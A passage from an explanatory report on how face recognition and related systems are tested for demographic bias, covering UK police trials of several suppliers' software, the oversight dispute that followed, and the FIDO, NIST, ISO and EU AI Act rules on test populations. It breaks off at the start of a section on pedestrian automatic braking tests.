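Arrest figures may also be a poor guide to whom the police search for. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) describes figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and the Guardian published. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people South Wales officers chose for officer-initiated scans in 2025, compared with 11% of people arrested and about 7% of the population. The scans covered only 271 people and are a different use of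 face recognition from searches of the national database. Still, a test weighted by arrests would have given ethnic minorities less than half their share of these scans.

### Idemia

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the software that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, chose for a new national face-matching service. The software made no errors at any threshold from 3052 to 3981 (each supplier has its own scale), because the lowest score for two pictures of the same recruit was 3981 and the highest for a recruit and another person was 3051. The laboratory left out comparisons between two recruits who were identical twins, because these scored as high as two pictures of one person.

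To look for differences between groups, the laboratory moved the threshold outside this range. At a threshold of 2010, 5% of searches for people not in the database returned a candidate. The rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women. Chance alone would produce differences this large across the six groups 6.8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit, so the laboratory did not count them as statistically significant. At a very strict threshold of 7727, the software found 90.2% of the Black women and 98.3% of the Asian men who were in the database, and the differences between groups were statistically significant.

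Biometric Update later reported that the laboratory found no demographic differences in Idemia's software, which is therefore true only for the range in which the software made no errors. The software still looks like an improvement on Cognitec's. When Cognitec's overall false positive rate was 2.7%, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and zero for White men. When Idemia's overall rate was 5%, it was 9.1% for Black women and 3.8% for White men.

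The gap between 3051 and 3981 may be narrower in police work, where pictures can be older and of lower quality than those of the recruits. The laboratory notes that the right threshold can depend on image quality.

### Walking past the police cameras

For live face recognition, the recruits joined the crowd at five real police deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff. Each was asked to walk past the cameras ten times, wearing a barcoded badge that staff scanned after each walk. They could talk and wear sunglasses or hats, but were told not to look down at their phones. The police watchlists did not include them. The laboratory saved the video and later ran the suppliers' software on it, with the laboratory's own photographs as the watchlist.

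The laboratory classes the Corsight test as a technology test because it uses stored video, but the test combines features of all three types. The recruits' identities were known, as in a scenario test, and the street, cameras and crowd were real, as in an operational test. The faces of roughly 132,000 people in the crowds gave the software a realistic workload, but the laboratory discarded their results because nobody knew who they were, so all the error rates come from the recruits' 3,988 walks.

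The custody photographs formed a watchlist many times longer than the police would use. When false alerts are rare, their number is roughly proportional to the length of the watchlist. The laboratory therefore divided the measured false alert rate by 10 to estimate the rate for a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, and by 100 for one of 1,800.

### How the laboratory defines "equitable"

In its first three reports, the laboratory considers a system equitable if the groups' results do not differ, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if the differences have no practical effect on people in real use.

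The laboratory reasons that results for different groups will never be exactly equal, even if the software treats them identically, because each group is a limited sample. It also argues that equity depends on how the police use a system, and that a threefold difference in false alerts matters little if hardly anyone in either group causes one. It therefore looks for differences under exaggerated conditions, with a huge watchlist and low thresholds, and then judges the system at realistic settings.

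The laboratory made the third criterion more exact for Corsight. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who aren't on the watchlist should cause a false alert. In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory judges a system inequitable if groups differ significantly and the false alert rate for the worst-affected group exceeds that limit.

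| Threshold | False alerts | Recruits who caused them | Verdict with 18,000 photographs | Verdict with 1,800 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0 | 0 | Equitable | Equitable |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | Equitable | Equitable |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | Not equitable | Equitable |
| 45 | 48 | 27 | Not equitable | Equitable |

At threshold 50, Black women caused false alerts on 2.67% of their walks with the full watchlist. That scales to 0.267% with 18,000 photographs, above the limit of 0.1%, and to 0.027% with 1,800, below it. A shorter watchlist makes false alerts rarer, but Black women remain just as over-represented among them. Comparing the rate with a limit is a reasonable way to judge a deployment, but a police force could turn an equitable system into an inequitable one by lengthening its watchlist, without changing the software.

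### Three people and seven alerts

At threshold 55, which some police deployments have used, a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man caused all seven alerts. The group rates imply that the woman caused five of them, in ten walks, and the men one each. The laboratory considered the system equitable at this threshold because it found no statistically significant difference between groups, but it also wrote that there were too few alerts to reveal one.

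These two statements fit together only if a lack of evidence for a difference counts as evidence of equality. A simple count shows how little the test could have detected. Suppose all three people had been Black. If three people are picked at random from the 111 Black and 168 White recruits, the chance that all three are Black is

(111 × 110 × 109) / (279 × 278 × 277) ≈ 6%

which is still above the 5% limit. The laboratory used a different statistical method, but no method can get much out of three people. Under this criterion, a smaller test is also easier to pass. With ten recruits, almost any system would qualify.

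A stricter criterion would be whether the worst-affected group's rate could plausibly exceed the College of Policing's limit. For Black women at threshold 55, the estimate with 18,000 photographs is 0.083%, or 1 in 1,200, with a standard error of the same size, so the true rate could easily be twice the limit. With 1,800 photographs, the true rate would probably be well below the limit.

The NEC test raises the same problem. At the default threshold of 0.60, the software recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and the other groups on 90%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large 5.1% of the time, just over the 5% limit for statistical significance, and Mansfield judged the software equitable across gender and ethnicity.

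He also found no significant imbalance in false alerts at that threshold, and judged them equitable by gender, ethnicity and age. Seven people caused false alerts with the final settings, four Asian and three Black. White recruits made 45% of the walks, so if everyone were equally likely to cause a false alert, the chance that none of the seven would be White is about 0.55^7, or 1.5%. All seven were aged 21 to 30, although the test had four age groups of similar size. The chance of seven people all falling into the same age group is about 1 in 4,000. Picking out a pattern after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence for it, but the age pattern is hard to dismiss as chance. The three people who caused false alerts in the Corsight test were also in their twenties.

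The Metropolitan Police has cited the NEC test as finding no statistically significant bias, but others have disputed that reading, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. Mansfield found a significant difference at the lower threshold of 0.56, where 22 of the 33 people who caused false alerts were Black, although Black recruits made only 29% of the walks. He recommended that the police use 0.60 or higher where possible.

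### What no false alerts among 60 Black women can show

At thresholds above 61, Corsight's software produced no false alerts. Since none of the 60 Black women in the test caused one, the rule of three implies that probably no more than 3/60, or 5%, of Black women would do so in a similar set of ten walks. This excludes a very poor system, because if 10% of Black women caused false alerts, the chance of seeing none among 60 would be about 0.2%. The chance would be about 30% if 2% did.

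The women made about 600 walks, but these weren't independent, since one woman caused five alerts at threshold 55. They therefore don't justify the much lower limit of 3/600, or 0.5%. In the worst case, 5% of Black women would cause a false alert every time they passed the cameras. Scaled to 18,000 photographs, that would be a rate of 0.5%, five times the College of Policing's limit. With 1,800 photographs it would be 0.05%, which is within the limit.

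The large watchlist thus partly makes up for the small number of people, and the test is reassuring about short watchlists but not about long ones. To show directly that fewer than 1 in 1,000 Black women cause a false alert, the laboratory would need to test about 3,000 of them and get no false alerts. NIST has photographs of enough people for that, but not video of them walking through a crowd.

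### Crowds, height and sunshine

Recognition rates varied at least as much between deployments as between demographic groups. The table shows how often the software recognised recruits who were on the watchlist, at a threshold of 0.60 for NEC and 55 for Corsight.

| Deployment in 2022 | Estimated crowd | Recruits | NEC | Corsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Street, London, 7 July | 24,000 | 71 | 90% | 84% |
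| Oxford Street, London, 14 July | 35,000 | 60 | 91% | 91% |
| Oxford Street, London, 16 July | 38,000 | 89 | 83% | 85% |
| Piccadilly Circus, London, 28 July | 28,000 | 136 | 89% | 93% |
| Queen Street, Cardiff, 13 August | 7,000 | 45 | 94% | 91% |

Corsight's results varied by 9 percentage points between deployments and by 8 between the six groups, from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men. Only the differences between deployments were statistically significant. Because different recruits attended each day, the effects of deployment and group are hard to separate. More Black recruits came on 28 July, when Corsight's software did best, so the high figure for Black men may be partly due to the day.

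The two products also differed in which days and groups they handled better, even though they processed the same video. NEC's software did well on 7 July, which was Corsight's worst day. Black women had the lowest recognition rate with NEC's software, and White men had the lowest with Corsight's. Police can't assume that one supplier's results apply to another's product.

Mansfield traced part of the variation to crowding. On 16 July, the busiest day, NEC's software recognised 77% of recruits shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of shorter people. The police cadets all attended that day, so the low recognition rate for under-21s, 84%, may reflect their height and the crowd as much as their age. If the cadets had come on a quiet day, the test might not have shown a lower rate for young people.

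All five days were bright and sunny, so the tests provide no evidence about performance in rain, at dusk or with winter clothing. Heat of up to 33°C in Cardiff caused the cameras to fail. Staff quickly set up a single replacement, which recorded smaller faces at less favourable angles. NEC's software recognised significantly fewer people in this video until the laboratory changed the face-detection settings and ran it again. In a live deployment, the people missed the first time would have left before police could rerun the video.

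### Who knew, and when

The Cognitec results caused a political dispute partly because of how long the government had known about them. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The Home Office published the report on 4 December 2025, the day it opened a consultation on new laws for police face recognition.

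The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing" because the office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. Biometric Update reported that representatives of the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, wrote that "policing cannot be left to mark its own homework". The association objected that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

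The government responded by planning to replace the software and relying on officers to guard against the bias. The Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025) describes Cognitec's algorithm as the one then in use and Idemia's as the one intended for the new national service. In *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the government wrote that the police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from the bias. It also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces, to examine retrospective face recognition and whether the bias had affected anyone.

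The laboratory excluded officers' decisions from all four tests. Trained officers who check each candidate could prevent many wrongful arrests, but the test results can't show how many.

### The position in late 2026

By March 2026, the data regulator, the ICO, had begun auditing individual forces. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had already paused live face recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes a later overview of the audits, which found that compliance was "inconsistent overall". The overview called for better training and record-keeping, and for forces to use search images from appropriate sources. In August, the regulator called on police to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, 2026,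 *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

Digital rights groups wanted limits on the use of face recognition as well as better management of it. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) describes a joint letter in which they set out the human rights protections they considered the minimum for any new law.

The government announced its plans on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a law that gives the police specific powers and duties for using face recognition, and an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. These plans are still only intentions, and they don't specify whether the new body will set a minimum number of test subjects or its own definition of "equitable".

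The inspectorate published its findings a week later. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence, and some did not make enough enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that the police had not fully replaced the old software at the time of the inspection.

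These findings weaken the government's argument that officers' checks make up for the bias. Pete Fussey, a professor at the University of Southampton who used to advise the police on face recognition, pointed out that meaningful human scrutiny is a legal requirement, yet some investigators had accepted the computer's suggestions without further checks. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said that police do not log their searches, so people could become suspects without learning why. If she is right, it will be hard to count how many people the bias has affected. Ben Russell, the police lead on face recognition, replied that the police remained committed to using it responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its possibilities.

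The inspectors also found that some officers had searched with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. In 2023, Mansfield had suggested testing the software on poorer pictures, which the laboratory could produce by degrading its existing ones. The Cognitec and Idemia tests used the original pictures.

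## Standards and laws that prescribe who is tested

The National Physical Laboratory decided for itself whom to recruit and what would count as equitable. Written rules specify some of these choices in advance for tests of face logins and online identity checks.

The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 sets out how to measure differences between demographic groups. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops passwordless login methods, certifies products under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Volume SP 800-63A-4 of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi et al., 2025) sets the rules for services that check people's identities for US federal agencies. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of systems it classes as high-risk.

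| Rules | Test population | Limit on a group's errors | Who checks | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | Sampled to suit the target population | Left to others | No checker of its own | Whatever the tester publishes |
| FIDO certification | 25, 100 or 245 people, with quotas | 6% false rejects, in an optional test | Accredited laboratory and FIDO | Overall error rates |
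| SP 800-63A-4 | Similar to the expected users, no minimum number | At most 25% worse than overall | Independent testers and assessors | Results, including those by group |
| EU AI Act | Representative for the intended purpose, no minimum number | No figure | Conformity assessment, from December 2027 | Accuracy, in the instructions for use |

### A standard for measuring differences

According to ISO (2024), testers can use ISO/IEC 19795-10 to compare matching errors across demographic groups, as well as how often a system fails to enrol people (store a first record of them), how often it fails to acquire an image, and how long people take to use the system. The standard applies to technology, scenario and operational tests. To use it, testers need to know the demographic make-up of the population of interest.

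The full text has 25 pages and costs 135 Swiss francs. ISO's free table of contents lists separate clauses on sampling the target population, sample size and the uncertainty of a measured difference. An annex contains a worked example of estimating the sample size. The clauses on reporting cover the experimental design, the intended application, the test population and the policy for setting thresholds.

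For comparing more than two groups, the standard includes M, the measure NIST prefers, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every group has the same error rate and approaches 1 if one of many groups has nearly all the errors. If x_i is the error rate of group i, n the number of groups and x̄ their average rate, the usual formula is

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n²x̄)

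If four groups have 10, 20, 40 and 320 false matches per million comparisons, the Gini coefficient of their rates is 1,900 / (2 × 16 × 97.5), or about 0.61. Like M, the coefficient would not change if every group's rate were ten times higher.

The standard discusses sex, age, weight, height, skin lightness, ethnicity, gender and language. It mentions glasses, clothing, pose, illness and disability as relevant but does not deal with them explicitly, although glasses and head coverings each raised the odds of failure at the kiosk nearly sevenfold. It also gives no guidance on finding the causes of a difference.

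According to Biometric Update's *Publication of ISO standard sets up biometric bias tests and measurement*, the standard passed its final vote unanimously, and Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades* was among those who praised it. The standard covers only systems that recognise individuals, so it does not apply to the gender classifiers she tested.

ISO reviewed the standard between January and April 2025 and now lists it as "to be revised", but the 2024 edition remains in force until a new one replaces it. NIST's guidelines cite the 2024 edition by date, so a new edition would not automatically change what they require.

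### FIDO's numbers and quotas

The FIDO Alliance runs two certification programmes, one for the part of a phone or other device that recognises its owner and one for software that compares a selfie with the photograph in an identity document. Both use scenario tests in an accredited laboratory. The Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of the requirements, from January 2025, as active.

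The laboratory counts transactions instead of single attempts. A transaction can include several attempts, up to a maximum that the vendor sets, and should take no more than 30 seconds. The *false reject rate* is the share of transactions in which the system rejects the right person. The *false accept rate* is the share in which it accepts somebody else.

| Certificate | Minimum number of subjects | Fewest in one age or skin-tone band | False accept limit | False reject limit |
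|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device, BioLevels 1 and 2, and selfie software, Level 1 | 25 | 7 | 1% | 7% |
| Selfie software, Level 2 | 100 | 25 | 0.033% | 5% or 7% |
| Device, BioLevels 1+ and 2+ | 245 | 62 | 0.01% | 5% |

One passage of the requirements also applies the 0.01% limit to BioLevel 2, but 25 people make only 300 pairs, far too few to demonstrate that rate. For iris recognition, a person's two eyes can count as two subjects, so 123 people are enough for the higher levels. Vendors at the 25-person levels must also support a false accept rate of 0.01% with their own test data from at least 245 subjects.

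A product passes if the upper 80% confidence limit of its error rate is below the maximum in the table. With no errors among n people, this limit is 1.61/n, compared with 3/n at 95% confidence. For 25 people it is 6.4%, just below the 7% allowed. At 95% confidence it would be 12%, so no product could pass a 25-person test.

Each person makes ten transactions, and the laboratory varies conditions such as lighting, pose and expression between them. The laboratory uses bootstrapping to avoid treating ten results from one person as if they came from ten people. A computer draws 245 people at random from the 245 who took part, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then draws from each person's transactions in the same way and calculates an error rate. After at least 1,000 repetitions, the laboratory finds the value that 80% of these error rates do not exceed.

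The quotas are the same for every product:

- people aged 18 to 30, 31 to 50, and 51 or over: 25–40% each
- men and women: 40–60% each, with "other" as an option that has no minimum
- Monk skin tones 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 10: 25–40% each

The FIDO Alliance requires test subjects to be representative of the target market in age and gender, but its quotas produce a roughly balanced sample. The quotas would be the same for a phone sold mainly in Japan as for one sold mainly in Nigeria, and they exclude everyone under 18.

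These quotas are a large improvement on tests of adversarial shirts, which mostly don't describe the wearers. A laboratory can't test a face login only on its own young staff, and a system that failed on nearly everyone with dark skin could not pass. But quotas only guarantee that each group is included, and 25 people are too few to compare groups. If a system accepts all seven people in a skin-tone band, up to 35% of people in that band could still be unable to use it. If it accepts all 62 people in a larger sample, the upper limit is just under 5%.

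The quotas apply to each attribute separately, so a laboratory could meet all of them with 245 people even if the 62 with dark skin were all men under 31. The test would then include no dark-skinned women, the group that every product in the *Gender Shades* re-test misclassified most often. All 62 could also have tone 7, the lightest in the band. FIDO's secretariat reviews test plans and might object, but only quotas for combinations of attributes would rule out such a sample.

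The subjects must also be motivated and experienced with the product, and the laboratory lets them practise before the test. This suits a phone that its owner unlocks many times a day, but it suits selfie software less well, since somebody opening a bank account may use it only once. FIDO does not require tests in every environment that would raise the false reject rate, because it treats such rejections as an inconvenience to the user.

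### What a certificate can hide

Suppose a phone always rejects nine of the 62 people in the darkest band and always accepts everyone else among the 245 subjects. Its false reject rate is 3.7%, with an upper 80% limit of about 4.5%. That is below the 5% allowed, even though the phone rejects 15% of the people in the darkest band.

This phone would fail FIDO's optional group test, which requires at least 245 subjects and a false reject rate below 6% in each age group, gender and skin-tone band. A product that rejected 0.1% of one group and 5.9% of another would pass. FIDO chose 6% from simulations, so that a group no different from the others would have less than a 5% chance of appearing different. This makes it unlikely that a vendor fails by chance, but it does not ensure that the test will detect a group with a real problem.

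The optional test leaves out false accepts, the error for which NIST found by far the larger differences between groups. The main test is also unlikely to reveal these differences, because the laboratory compares all the subjects with one another. Two genders, three age groups and three skin-tone bands make 18 combinations. If 245 people are spread evenly over these, only about 5% of the comparisons are between people from the same combination. If all false accepts came from those comparisons, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 1 in 520 for strangers of the same gender, age group and skin-tone band. A more varied set of subjects therefore tends to lower the measured false accept rate.

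The laboratory's report gives the subjects' demographics, how they were recruited and how closely they matched the target population. The laboratory sends it to the vendor and FIDO, and only the vendor may share it further, so the public sees just a few overall figures. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists a false reject rate of 4.40% for Candour's software, certified at Level 1. If the test had the minimum of 25 people, that is 11 rejections in 250 transactions. A customer reading the list could not tell whether all 11 involved people over 50, or people with dark skin.

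Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program* says the programme lets vendors demonstrate "lack of bias", but the group test is optional, and a certificate awarded without it doesn't demonstrate that. The first company to receive a certificate, iProov, also supplied one of the four editors of the requirements. Companies often help to write the standards they must meet because they know the technology, but they have little reason to make a demanding group test compulsory.

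### Retries and people who cannot enrol

Counting transactions reflects what users care about most, which is whether they get in. It can also hide a good deal of trouble. Suppose a system fails on 5% of attempts by people in group A and 20% of attempts by people in group B, allows three attempts, and fails independently each time. The false reject rates are

- group A: 0.05³ ≈ 0.01%
- group B: 0.20³ = 0.8%

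Both rates are far below FIDO's limits, but people in group B need a second attempt four times as often. Measuring transaction times would reveal the difference, and ISO/IEC 19795-10 has a clause on comparing them between groups.

FIDO's false reject rate includes failures to acquire, so a transaction counts as a rejection if the camera obtains no usable image in any of the attempts. A product that failed as often as System B did in the kiosk test (7%) would exceed even FIDO's most lenient limit.

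The rules are weaker for people who can't enrol. If a device fails three times to store a first record of a person, the laboratory recruits another person and doesn't count the one who failed in the false reject rate. The report to FIDO includes the share of people who failed to enrol, but the certification criteria set no limit on it. A phone that couldn't enrol a third of dark-skinned users might still pass if the laboratory found enough people it could enrol.

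### Photographs, screens and masks

A *presentation attack* on a face login tries to fool the camera with an object, such as a photograph of the phone's owner, a screen playing a video of the owner or a mask of the owner's face. Many systems therefore include a detector meant to tell a live face from a copy. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing such detectors and reporting the results. FIDO requires tests with 15 people and 14 types of attack, and its requirements take several definitions and part of their reporting list from the ISO/IEC standard.

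A type of attack is a set of objects made by the same method, so prints from two models of printer count as two types. FIDO sorts the types by difficulty:

- Level A attacks take less than a day, need no expertise and use material such as a photograph from social media, which the attacker prints or shows on a phone.
- Level B attacks take up to a week and need some skill or better material, such as a video of the person or a paper mask.
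- Level C attacks take longer and need experts, for example to make a silicone mask.

The laboratory selects six types of attack object from Level A and eight from Level B, and it must tailor four of the Level B types to the product. Level C is not part of the test. Staff make one object of each type for each of the 15 people, 210 objects in all, and use each object ten times, for a total of 2,100 attacks. In 2021, FIDO reduced the number of people from 25 to 15 and raised the number of Level B types from six to eight.

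The result is the share of attacks in which the whole system accepts the attacker as the real person. For selfie software, no type of attack may succeed in more than 7% of its 150 attempts, and no more than 4% of all 2,100 attempts may succeed. The 7% limit also applies to the highest device levels, while the limit for lower levels is 15%.

These attacks are repeated trials on 15 faces, so a product could pass while giving one of those people almost no protection. If a printed photograph of one person fooled the system all ten times and photographs of the other 14 people never did, the success rate would be 10/150, or 6.7%, and the product would pass. Selfie software could accept eight of the 14 attack types every time for that person and still pass, because 80 successes in 2,100 attacks is 3.8%.

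FIDO applies its age and gender quotas to these 15 people but only requires the laboratory to report their skin tones. It sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed within each group. Skin tone could affect the results if a detector relies on reflections or fine detail, which depend on exposure. But with perhaps five people in each skin-tone band, an attack could fail on all five and still succeed on up to 45% of all people in that band.

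A detector can also reject a real person as a photograph. Making it stricter lets fewer attacks succeed but may cause more of these rejections, possibly more in some groups than in others. Vendors set the threshold, and the laboratory has to keep it fixed across both kinds of test, so a vendor can't use a strict setting for attacks and a lenient one for real users.

### NIST's 25% rule

Temoshok and colleagues limit how much performance may differ between demographic groups in services that check a person's identity before opening an online account. If such a service compares an applicant's face with the photograph in a document, its false match rate must be no more than 1 in 10,000 and its false non-match rate no more than 1 in 100. Performance for a demographic group may be at most 25% worse than for the overall population. For example, if the overall false non-match rate is 0.6%, no group's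 rate may exceed 0.75%.

The threshold must be the same for everyone, as NIST's researchers had argued it should be. The groups must include those defined by sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance. Services must have independent organisations test their algorithms periodically, including how they perform for each group. They must also assess the technology with people, devices and conditions substantially similar to those in real use. A test in an evenly lit office would not be enough for a service whose customers take selfies at home on cheap phones.

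A separate limit of one false positive in 1,000 applies when a service searches its whole database to check whether an applicant already has an account under another name. The test must use a database at least 90% as large as the real one; a smaller one would produce fewer false positives. A person must review a search result before the service may refuse to enrol an applicant because of it.

Applying the 25% rule reliably takes far more people than FIDO's tests use. Suppose a system has a true false non-match rate of 0.6% in every group, and a tester compares one pair of photographs for each of 1,000 people in a group. Six errors are expected. Eight or more would break the rule, which happens by chance about 26% of the time, so a system with equal error rates could easily fail when several groups are tested. A group with a true rate of 1.2%, twice the overall rate, would have about a 9%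 chance of passing. In a group of 62 people, a single error gives a rate of 1.6%, more than twice the 0.75% limit. This rule makes small tests easy to fail, whereas the UK laboratory's criteria made them easy to pass. The guidelines set no minimum number of subjects and instead require tests to conform to ISO/IEC 19795-10, which has clauses on sample size and uncertainty.

For false matches, differences between groups may be a bigger obstacle than sample size. In NIST's 2022 results, even the algorithm that varied least between groups had a false match rate in its worst group more than six times the geometric mean of all the groups. NIST paired people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The 25% rule looks very hard to meet if assessors do the same. Random pairing would leave out most false matches within groups, so a system could appear to comply. The guidelines leave the choice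 of pairing method to the ISO/IEC standards.

The guidelines list skin tone but not ethnicity or region of birth, although NIST found some of the highest false match rates among people from East Asia. A test that sorted people by skin tone alone would group many East Asians with Europeans and average their rates.

A relative rule can also reject the safer product. One system might have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for every group, and another a rate of 1 in 100,000 overall and 1 in 20,000 for its worst group. The second system's rate is at most half the first's for every group, but only the first complies. An absolute limit, like FIDO's 6%, still allows large differences between groups whose rates fall below it. Requiring both would be more informative than requiring one.

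FIDO's approach is also stricter in one respect, because it counts failures to acquire as rejections. A false non-match rate covers only people whose images the system has compared. A service could therefore meet the limit of 1 in 100 even if its camera failed to capture a much larger share of people, though the required assessment in realistic conditions should reveal such failures.

Services must publish their test results. A summary is enough if it shows performance against the limits and across the tested groups. None of the other three sets of rules requires a company to publish as much about groups.

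Other organisations check whether a service complies. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, published criteria for this volume of the guidelines in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, a spokeswoman said the criteria turn NIST's requirements "into things an assessor can check". Services certified under the previous version can keep their certificates until their next three-yearly assessment, so some may not face the 25% rule for a while. NIST has promised its own conformance criteria.

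### The AI Act's postponed duties

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data used to test a high-risk system to be sufficiently representative for its intended purpose, including of the people on whom it is to be used. The data must also reflect the setting of use, such as its geography and how people there behave. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, including resistance to inputs designed to cause errors. Altered signs and printed shirts are examples of such inputs. Providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use.

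This covers the test conditions as well as the test population. The Act doesn't specify how many people are enough, which groups to report or how large a difference is acceptable. A provider could reasonably argue for either a proportional or a balanced sample. The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume that its system complies with the corresponding requirement.

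Those standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had been published.

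The two most relevant draft standards were still in development. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards* lists prEN 18281, on methods for evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, and prEN 18283, on bias. According to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, the bias draft covers the data used to assess a system as well as the data used to build it. Its scope includes bias that is unwanted "according to their specification of the AI system", where "their" refers to the provider and the organisation using the system. If the final standard relied only on that specification, a company could find little bias because its specification was minimal.

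The delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that most duties for high-risk systems would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. Articles 10 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and, as the European Parliament reports, from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The rule on representative test data cannot be enforced before those dates.

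### Collecting sensitive data to find bias

To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a tester has to know which group each person belongs to. European data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnic origin and health, and to biometric data that identify a person, but not to age or sex. The status of skin tone is less clear, because a record of it may reveal ethnic origin. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that data protection law continues to apply alongside the AI Act.

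The Act therefore includes an exception, formerly in Article 10(5) and now in *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). It allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, limit reuse and record why they needed the data. They may not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

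The Omnibus extended this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias. The European Union justified the change on the grounds that the way an organisation uses a system can also cause bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the exception strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review.

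The conditions protect people from companies that collect ethnic data for one purpose and keep it for another, but they also make some good tests harder. A provider relying on the exception could not send its labelled photographs to an independent laboratory, the kind of check that FIDO and NIST require. Once it had deleted the data, it also could not test next year's version on the same people, which *Actionable Auditing* did with the parliamentary portraits.

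The requirement to try synthetic data first may also cause disputes. For example, synthetic images of faces can't show whether a kiosk's camera underexposes dark skin, because the camera didn't take them.

A laboratory that recruits volunteers can rely on explicit consent, which data protection law also accepts. FIDO's laboratories can ask subjects for their age, gender and skin tone, keep their names out of the report and prevent the vendor from storing their pictures. The ban on storing pictures also stops the vendor from tuning its next product to the test subjects. But consent is hard to obtain from everyone who passes a street camera or appears in an old photograph, so tests in real places are the most likely to lack group labels. Quotas for age, gender and skin tone also can't correct for other differences between volunteers and people who would refuse.

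## Pedestrian detection and automatic braking

Automatic braking tests use a mannequin on a moving platform instead of a real pedestrian, because a car that failed to stop could kill a volunteer. Regulators and rating bodies decide what the mannequin looks like, how it moves and how the test is lit.

An automatic emergency braking system detects an imminent collision, using cameras and often radar, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Manufacturers now fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) sold in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The systems help least in darkness, when nearly three-quarters of the country's fatal pedestrian crashes happen. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking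 performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) cites research in which systems that detect pedestrians cut the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but showed no such benefit at night on unlit roads.

### Two mannequins and twelve combinations

In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which sets minimum performance requirements for these systems. The table shows its pedestrian tests, as given in *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The second column gives the point on the car's front that would hit the mannequin if the car did not brake.

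| Mannequin | Point of impact | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | A quarter of the way across | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | Middle | 10–60 km/h | Daylight; dark with low beams; dark with high beams |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | Middle | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Child stepping out from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h | Middle | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
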